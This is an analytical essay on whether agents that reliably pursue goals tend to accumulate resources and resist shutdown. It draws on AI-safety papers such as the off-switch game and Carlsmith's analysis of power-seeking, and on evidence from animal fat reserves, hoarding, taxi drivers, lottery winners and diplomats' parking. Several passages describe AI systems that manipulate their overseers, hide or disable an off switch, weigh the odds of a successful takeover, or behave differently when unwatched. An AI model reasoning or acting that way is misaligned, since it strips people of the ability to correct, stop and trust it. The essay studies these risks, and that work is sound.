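Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving an AI the single final goal of shutting down, then putting an obstacle in its way. Developers could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the AI access in exchange for useful work. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against people. Its target is shutdown itself, so the first of the five conditions, that the target lies beyond the shutdown, fails. Thornley's assumptions can all hold, but the AI prefers that the button be pressed and tries to get it pressed.

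An AI that has shut down can't keep checking that it succeeded, so Goldstein and Robinson expect less of the endless checking that Bostrom described. But if the AI wants only a temporary shutdown, it may first set up defenses so that nobody permanently disables it while it is off. Soares and colleagues worried in 2015 that an AI that wants to be shut down might manipulate people into doing it, but Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious.

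This design separates resisting shutdown from gathering resources, which usually go together. The AI has no reason to avoid shutdown, but it might still gather computing power to crack the safe.

#### Waiting for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that wants what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. Neth explains the model in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it immediately is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses,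 the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

Rob should let Alice stop him because, if she refuses, he learns that the hotel would have been a mistake. Thornley instead assumes that interfering changes only the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. If Rob asks, only good bookings go ahead, and they are worth 30 on average. If he prevents Alice from refusing, bad bookings go ahead too, and the average falls to 10.

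The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If he thinks the value is between −10 and 90, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she misjudges what she wants. Asking is now worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If ε is 2%, Rob might still be willing to hear Alice's opinion, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

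Neth also argues that an agent may not value learning at all. The proof assumes that Rob maximizes expected utility and is certain that he will update his beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or that doubts its own reasoning, may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human isn't fully rational, a robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain, but Neth's example shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

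Neth's criticism undermines the guarantee but not the counterexample. If Rob is unsure enough and Alice's answers are reliable enough, maximizing expected utility itself gives him a reason to keep his off switch working. But people would have to get Rob's initial beliefs about Alice right, even though the design was meant to free them from having to specify her preferences correctly.

### Is the incentive independent of goals?

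*The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026) argues that an agent's incentive to reduce human control doesn't depend on its goal. If people can override an agent, there is always some chance that they will stop it before it finishes, so other things being equal, it does better when they are less likely to stop it. The delivery robot's chance of success rises from 0.45 to 0.81 whether the parcel contains medicine or a bomb.

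But Clark's argument excludes many goals and agents. The goal must require the agent's own continued operation, so it can't be one that the agent could delegate. The agent's preferences must be complete, which excludes the agents Thornley wants to train. The agent must also be "settled", meaning that it sees no value in correction, even of its own mistakes. A robot that expects its owner to stop it mainly when it is heading for a ditch isn't settled and has a reason to keep its switch working. The incentive to avoid being switched off is independent of goals only among agents that meet these conditions. Clark acknowledges that with the conditions attached, the claim is "nearly analytic", or true almost by definition.

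Clark also denies that an incentive predicts resistance. The net gain from trying to reduce human control is

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ the gain if it does, and c the cost of trying. The chance that it provokes an intervention is p, d′ is the loss in that case, and d is the loss the agent expects if it does nothing. For the delivery robot, d is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, and Δ is 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36. Suppose trying costs nothing, but the owner notices every failed attempt and switches the robot off for certain, so that d′ is 0.9. Then

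R = 0.36q − 0.45(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is above about 0.56, so a robot with an even chance of getting away with tampering does better to leave the switch alone.

Clark's more original argument is about agents with good intentions. An agent that values human welfare would defeat its own goal by wiping people out, but it might still gain by manipulating the few who can override it. Clark puts the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators at roughly 20,000, out of 8.1 billion people. If manipulation harms only the people it deceives, it harms about one person in 400,000, which is a small loss when the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare. The loss is much larger if unaccountable rule also counts as a harm to everyone under it, and some goals might rule out manipulation altogether. A care robot that wants its owner to be healthy might hide its off switch for the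 owner's sake, unless its target also includes respecting the owner's decision to switch it off.

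## Do animals and people who reliably reach their goals accumulate without limit?

We can test the inference on animals and people instead of invented robots. A squirrel finds food and a commuter gets to work despite many kinds of interference, and both need energy and must stay alive to do it. Researchers have measured how much animals eat, carry and hide, and how people behave when they suddenly become richer. Most gather far less than they could, but their reasons may differ. They may have enough, want something else more, or find that getting more is too dangerous or too much work. The reason matters because a more capable system might not face the same dangers.

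### Why animals don't get as fat as they can

Fat is the main energy store an animal carries. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, compare storing it to building a sea wall. Engineers can always make a wall higher, but each extra meter costs more than the last and protects against a rarer wave. Similarly, each extra kilogram of fat protects against a rarer, longer shortage, while the animal burns more energy carrying it. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, men have enough fat to survive about three weeks without food, and women about six. That is probably enough to survive most illnesses that stop a person from eating.

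Diminishing returns explain why an animal would gain little by getting fatter, and predators can make extra fat a disadvantage. Ydenberg, Dekker and colleagues (2010), in *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management*, studied dunlins, small wading birds that spend the winter on an estuary in British Columbia. Peregrine falcons were scarce there in the 1970s and common by the 1990s. Allowing for body size, dunlins were on average 2.4 grams lighter in the 1990s than in the 1970s. The difference was about 4 grams in autumn, when falcons were most numerous, and disappeared by late March, when there were almost none. To stay safe, the dunlins had also begun to spend about three hours a day flying over the sea instead of resting on the shore, which used more energy. But this extra flying could itself have made them thinner, and other things had changed on the estuary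 in the meantime.

An experiment with captive ducks gives better evidence about the cause. Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, gave 42 teal and 28 tufted ducks as much food as they wanted. For a week at a time, the researchers drove a radio-controlled car at some of the birds until the birds took off. Teal lost 45 grams on average if chased in two sessions a day, 57 if chased in four, and 19 if not chased. Tufted ducks lost 117 grams if chased and 36 if not. The chased ducks also ate less, although they could have eaten enough to replace the energy they used in flight.

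Being lighter helps a bird escape. The researchers used standard equations for the power a bird has available for flight and the power it needs, with its mass m in kilograms. Dividing one by the other gives

power available ÷ power needed = 21.94m^(2/3) ÷ 6.333m^(7/6) ≈ 3.46 ÷ √m

A bird that loses a sixth of its weight therefore increases this ratio by nearly 10%. Spare fuel can make a duck less likely to survive, just as carrying a second can of fuel could stop the delivery robot from crossing a weak bridge.

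Wild great tits seem to make the same adjustment. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins found in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* that the weight of British great tits changed as the number of sparrowhawks changed after 1950. Individual birds were adjusting their own weight, so the change was not simply due to hawks eating the heavier ones.

But the pattern doesn't always appear. Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, exposed 56 captive great tits to stuffed predators, alarm calls and chases for several days, and to short and unpredictable rations for several more. The birds' weight didn't change significantly in either period, but their resting metabolism fell by about 7% when food was short. They had prepared for scarcity by reducing the energy they needed instead of storing more, an option that arguments about resources tend to leave out.

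### Limits that outlast their causes

Speakman and Elmquist think that the human body resists getting too thin or too fat but mostly ignores changes in between. Americans gain about 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays, for example, and don't usually lose it afterward. On this view, the lower limit protects against illness and supports reproduction, while the upper limit evolved because predators caught fatter individuals more often. Once our ancestors had largely escaped predators, random mutations could shift the upper limit with little harm to survival. It shifted less in some people than in others, and those people stay fairly lean even in rich countries, where food is cheap and plentiful.

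This is a hypothesis, and the indifferent zone is controversial. *Fatness and fitness* argues that an animal's current reserves affect its future risks, so it should aim for the single level that minimizes its overall risk of death. A range makes sense only if reacting to a change has disadvantages of its own. The disagreement resembles the one between satisficing and maximizing, except that here even a maximizer has a best amount of fat and no reason to exceed it.

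Extremely obese patients have survived medically supervised fasts of up to 382 days, far longer than any illness or hungry season would require. So some people store an enormous amount of fat when food is cheap. Yet after some 50 years of abundant food, fewer than 40% of Americans are obese. If the hypothesis is right, a drawback to accumulating can produce an internal limit that keeps working in many individuals, though not all, long after the drawback is gone.

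### Hidden food and unfinished bushes

Food hidden in the ground doesn't slow an animal down, so a hoard can be much larger than a fat reserve. In *An effort toward molecular biology of food deprivation induced food hoarding*, researchers grouped hungry mice by how much food they hoarded. One group stored an average of 37 grams, more than their own weight, while another stored about 12 grams and a third barely 1. The amount had no significant relationship to body weight, which suggests that similar needs can lead to very different amounts of gathering.

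Stored food can spoil, and its owner can forget where it is or lose it to thieves, according to *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*. In *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*, red squirrels still made many stores around their nest trees in two years with plenty of seeds, but the density of the stores leveled off once food was above a certain threshold.

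An animal may also hoard food without considering whether it is worth having. O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025), in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, gave seven coal tits small pieces of peanut, some soaked in bitter quinine. The birds ate 71% of the plain pieces they took but only 22% of the bitter ones, and hid 16% of the plain pieces and 45% of the bitter ones. They were equally likely to hide an unfinished piece whether it was plain or bitter. In a second experiment with larger pieces, they hid 66% of the plain ones they took and 55% of the bitter ones.

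O'Hagan and colleagues conclude that hoarding is largely automatic. Bitter nuts aren't worthless, since the birds ate some when they had nothing else in sight, but the experiment suggests that an animal can gather resources without working out what they are for. Natural selection can favor hoarding because it usually helps, and the habit then continues in cases where it helps less. An engineer might similarly build a robot that always loads spare fuel.

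Animals also leave food behind when they could easily eat more. The biologist Eric Charnov explained this in 1976 with his marginal value theorem. Suppose a bird can eat 10 berries from a bush in the first minute, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and the last one in the fourth. The table gives its average number of berries per minute, including flight time to the next bush.

| Minutes in each bush | Berries eaten | Next bush ½ minute away | Next bush 2 minutes away | Next bush 8 minutes away |
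|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | **6.7** | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.4 | **4.0** | 1.6 |
| 3 | 19 | 5.4 | 3.8 | **1.7** |
| 4 | 20 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A bird that wants as many berries as possible should leave a bush after one minute if the next one is very close. If the next one is far away, it should stay three minutes, because 19 berries in 11 minutes, including travel, is slightly better than 20 in 12. In general, it should leave once another minute in the bush would yield less than its overall average per minute. The bird therefore never finishes a bush, even though it has no limit on how much it wants. So we can't tell from an abandoned bush whether an animal has had enough or has gone to find more elsewhere.

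### Workers and cells that die for the whole

Some living things that reliably reach their goals don't protect themselves at all in certain circumstances. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her body. Adam Tofilski and colleagues reported in 2008 that in *Forelius pusillus*, a Brazilian ant, a few workers stay outside each evening to hide the nest entrance with sand. Most of them don't survive the night. Cells also destroy themselves as a normal part of development. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, 131 of the 1,090 body cells that form in a developing hermaphrodite die on schedule.

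A worker ant rarely has offspring, and its genes spread mainly through the relatives it protects. Its death needn't prevent the outcome that natural selection favored, because the rest of the colony can still reach that target, as in the earlier discussion of off switches. A steerer that is part of a larger system can therefore be very reliable at its task without resisting its own death or shutdown.

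But these deaths also make the larger system harder to destroy. The ants die closing a nest that the colony needs, and a body whose damaged cells kill themselves is less likely to develop tumors. If a cell loses this ability and keeps dividing, its descendants can outnumber the cells that still die when they should, unless the body finds and removes them. So a limit on each part can break down if parts without it leave more copies.

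### Work, windfalls and savings

Some people store very little even though they could store more. In 1982, the anthropologist James Woodburn described hunter-gatherer societies, including the Hadza, in which people eat most of their food within a few days of getting it and own few things that they can't carry. They may still eat reliably. Speakman and Elmquist cite evidence that hunter-gatherers have a more secure food supply than subsistence farmers, who do store crops. Woodburn emphasized that people in these societies expect a successful hunter to share. A hunter who tried to build a private store would have to refuse his neighbors. He may not want to refuse them, he may fear their reaction, or both, and we can't tell which from how little he stores.

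New York taxi drivers seemed to offer a clearer case, because many rent a cab by the shift and can go home when they like. A driver who wants to earn as much as possible for a given number of hours should work longer on busy days and stop early on slow ones. In 1997, Colin Camerer and three other economists reported that drivers instead tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if they had a daily target. For example, a driver with a target of $200 would stop after ten hours at $20 an hour, but after eight at $25.

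The economist Henry Farber disputed this. Researchers calculate a driver's hourly earnings by dividing the day's income by the hours worked, so errors in the recorded hours can create the appearance of a target. If a record shows eight hours when the driver worked ten, the day looks both shorter and better paid than it was. Camerer and his colleagues tried to correct for such errors. In 2005, Farber found that the decision to stop depended mainly on how long a driver had been working, and that income had little clear effect. In 2015, using electronic records of New York taxi trips over five years, he found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more. Most drivers therefore probably don't have a strict daily income target. They still go home to eat and sleep, just as a bird that maximizes its feeding rate still leaves one bush for another.

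Lottery prizes give a more direct test, since winners get money without having to do anything more for it. A prize would not make people work less if they wanted as much money as possible, while a large enough prize would make them stop working altogether if they wanted only a fixed amount. Guido Imbens and colleagues surveyed Massachusetts winners who received their prizes in yearly installments, and reported in 2001 that these winners earned about 11 cents less for each extra dollar of prize money a year. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners earned about 1.1 kronor less each year for every 100 they had won. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues later used American tax records and found a larger effect than in Sweden, with household earnings falling by about $2.30 a year for every $100 of extra wealth.

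A Swede who won a million kronor typically earned only about 11,000 less a year. Most winners kept working but used part of the prize to fund more free time. Work can also provide company and a sense of purpose, so staying in a job doesn't prove that someone still wants more money.

Savings level off for a similar reason. In Christopher Carroll's 1997 model, households save in case they lose income, but they would rather spend now than later. Each extra month of savings protects against a less likely disaster, so at some point the household prefers to spend. If its target is three months' income, it saves when it has less than that and spends some of the surplus when it has more. The model works much less well for the very rich, who keep saving far beyond what any plausible emergency would require. Carroll suggested that they value wealth for itself or for the status and power it brings.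 To the extent that they value it for itself, wealth is a final goal and their accumulation isn't instrumental convergence.

### Fortunes, rivals and energy

At 33, Andrew Carnegie wrote himself a note saying that he would never try to earn more than $50,000 a year and would give away the rest. He then spent three more decades building a steel empire, which he sold in 1901. He gave away most of the money before he died, but he hadn't kept to his threshold. Armstrong feared that a satisficing machine might also abandon its threshold by rewriting itself, which Carnegie didn't need to do.

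Alexander the Great, by contrast, turned back because his exhausted soldiers refused to go any further. This was in 326 BC, after he had conquered the Persian Empire and reached the Punjab. As far as we know, he would have gone on if they had been willing.

People like this are a tiny minority, and we hear about them because they accumulated so much, so they are a poor guide to how often goal pursuit becomes unlimited. But a rare type of agent can still have a great effect. If one person in a million wants to conquer a continent and one in a hundred of those can do it, a population of a billion would include ten such people.

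Competition can also lead those with modest aims to accumulate without limit. A country that only wants to be safe may build more weapons because its neighbor has, and the neighbor may then respond. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that returns in a contest needn't diminish as long as the opponent keeps competing and takes back what was just won. Firms face a similar pressure when a rival can undercut them. As with the regulators in Ashby's theory, an opponent that keeps inventing new threats can create a need for ever more capacity. But this need comes from the rivalry, and it ends if the rivals agree to stop or one of them gives up.

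Humanity's total energy use can grow for centuries even if each person would be satisfied with a finite amount. It has increased roughly thirtyfold since 1800, while the population has increased about eightfold, so the average person uses around four times as much. But energy use per person in the United States has fallen since the 1970s, although Americans have become much richer. World consumption keeps rising largely because there are more people and because people in poorer countries are getting things that people in richer countries already had.

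Even limited accumulation can harm others. Speakman and Elmquist mention the hypothesis that early humans drove many large animals to extinction by killing far more than they needed for food. If so, people permanently harmed other species long before anyone planned for unlimited growth.

### Values or costs?

Grace uses her own goals to question whether most goals would lead an AI to take over the world. She wants some good romance, for example, but doesn't think trying to take over the universe is the best way to find it. She thinks the same is true of most of her other goals, and she spends very little time trying to seize control of anything.

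Grace's argument is mainly about the effort and time a takeover would require. She says that taking over the universe would probably help with romance if she could do it for free, but "taking over the universe is not free". It would be extraordinarily difficult and leave her no time for dating. She accepts that it would probably be easier for an AI, but asks how much easier, since the difference would have to turn the attempt from laughably unhelpful into obviously the best option.

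Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank rests on his values, so making the robbery easier wouldn't change his mind. But if Grace's goals were all that restrained her, she might decide to take over once it became easy enough.

These explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because what people value and what is practical usually lead to the same behavior. A reader of Grace's essay suggested that people don't try to take over the universe because it is both impossible and undesirable. Either reason would be enough to stop them, so the fact that nobody tries is no evidence of which one does.

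Grace also doubts that greater intelligence makes power easy to get. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and points out that elephants don't rule over gnats, despite being smarter. Much of what people can do depends on money, allies, legal rights and what earlier generations discovered. Corporations have many of these advantages and pursue goals that differ from the public's. They seek power and cause problems, but so far people have mostly kept them under control.

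Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that even if slightly superhuman systems do best by cooperating, a single AI will eventually be capable enough to take over. One answer is that the capability needed to do so will rise too, as people get better at controlling AI and use some systems to guard against others. The two sides disagree about how long the disadvantages of trying to take over will continue to restrain AI, and neither needs to assume that AI will have values like Thorstad's.

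In a later essay, Carlsmith breaks the decision to seize power into parts that help separate the two explanations. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and flee abroad. Let p be her chance of getting away with it. A is how much she values the money and the life it would buy, I is how much she minds the lying and stealing, F is how bad it would be to fail, and S is how satisfied she is with her present job. In simplified form, she steals if

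p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Suppose A is 30, I is 15, F is 40 and S is 10. With an even chance of success, the left side is −12.5, which is below S, so she stays honest. She would steal if her chance of success rose above about 91%. If I were 25 instead, the left side could never exceed 5, and she would stay honest even if success were certain. The two versions of this employee therefore behave differently only when the chance of success is above about 91%.

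Carlsmith adds that an agent with many possible routes to power can look for one that avoids its scruples. If the employee minds deceiving her colleagues (25) more than altering a record that nobody will read (15), she may be willing to alter the record even when she wouldn't deceive them. An AI that could take over easily by almost any method would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method it didn't much mind. Even a small benefit from being in control might then be enough to motivate it. But choosing a different route only avoids objections to particular methods. An agent that dislikes ruling over people against their will objects to every route, because the dislike lowers A itself.

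Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible, though not certain, that the first superintelligent AI could be in such a position if progress is very fast. He also observes that people prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. A society that used both methods would find it hard to tell how much each had contributed.

### When taking more becomes easy

Finding out which kind of limit an agent has requires making it easier or safer for the agent to take more. If it then takes much more, difficulty or danger was holding it back. If it takes about the same, it probably has enough or cares about something else. For animals, easily available food and safety from predators provide such a test. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* describes snowfinches high in the mountains, where predators are probably scarce. They are fattest in midwinter and lose much of their fat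 between February and March. If predators alone kept birds lean, we might expect these birds to stay fat, but they seem to give up reserves once starvation becomes less likely. However, the researchers didn't measure predation, and carrying fat takes energy even without predators.

Diplomats' parking in New York is a better test of human scruples. Until late 2002, immunity let United Nations diplomats ignore parking fines. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel reported in 2007 that diplomats had left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid over five years. Kuwait's diplomats averaged more than 200 each a year, while Sweden's and Norway's had none. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic license plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%.

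The fine was effectively zero for everyone, so the differences between countries probably reflect what the diplomats thought was acceptable, although some embassies may have had stricter rules. The fall after 2002 clearly shows the effect of cost. Each explanation is therefore right about some people, but an observer might not have been able to guess which people before the immunity became an issue. Parking is also a very small temptation, so whether someone pays parking fines may not predict whether they would take $10 million if it were safe.

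Even the most encouraging results about people may not apply to machines. People grow up among others of about equal strength who punish selfishness, and their values may partly come from that. If so, human restraint might last after the threat of punishment is gone, just as the upper limit on body fat still works in many people after the danger behind it has gone. A machine would have such restraint only if its design or training put it there.

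Engineers can run a version of the parking test on a machine. They could give it a task that needs ten hours of computing time and let it take more, varying how much effort the extra time requires and how likely anyone is to notice. A machine that takes ten hours in every case probably has no use for more. If it takes ten hours when someone is checking and a thousand when nobody is, the checking limited it. The machine must not be able to tell that the unwatched condition is a test, or it may behave as if someone were watching.
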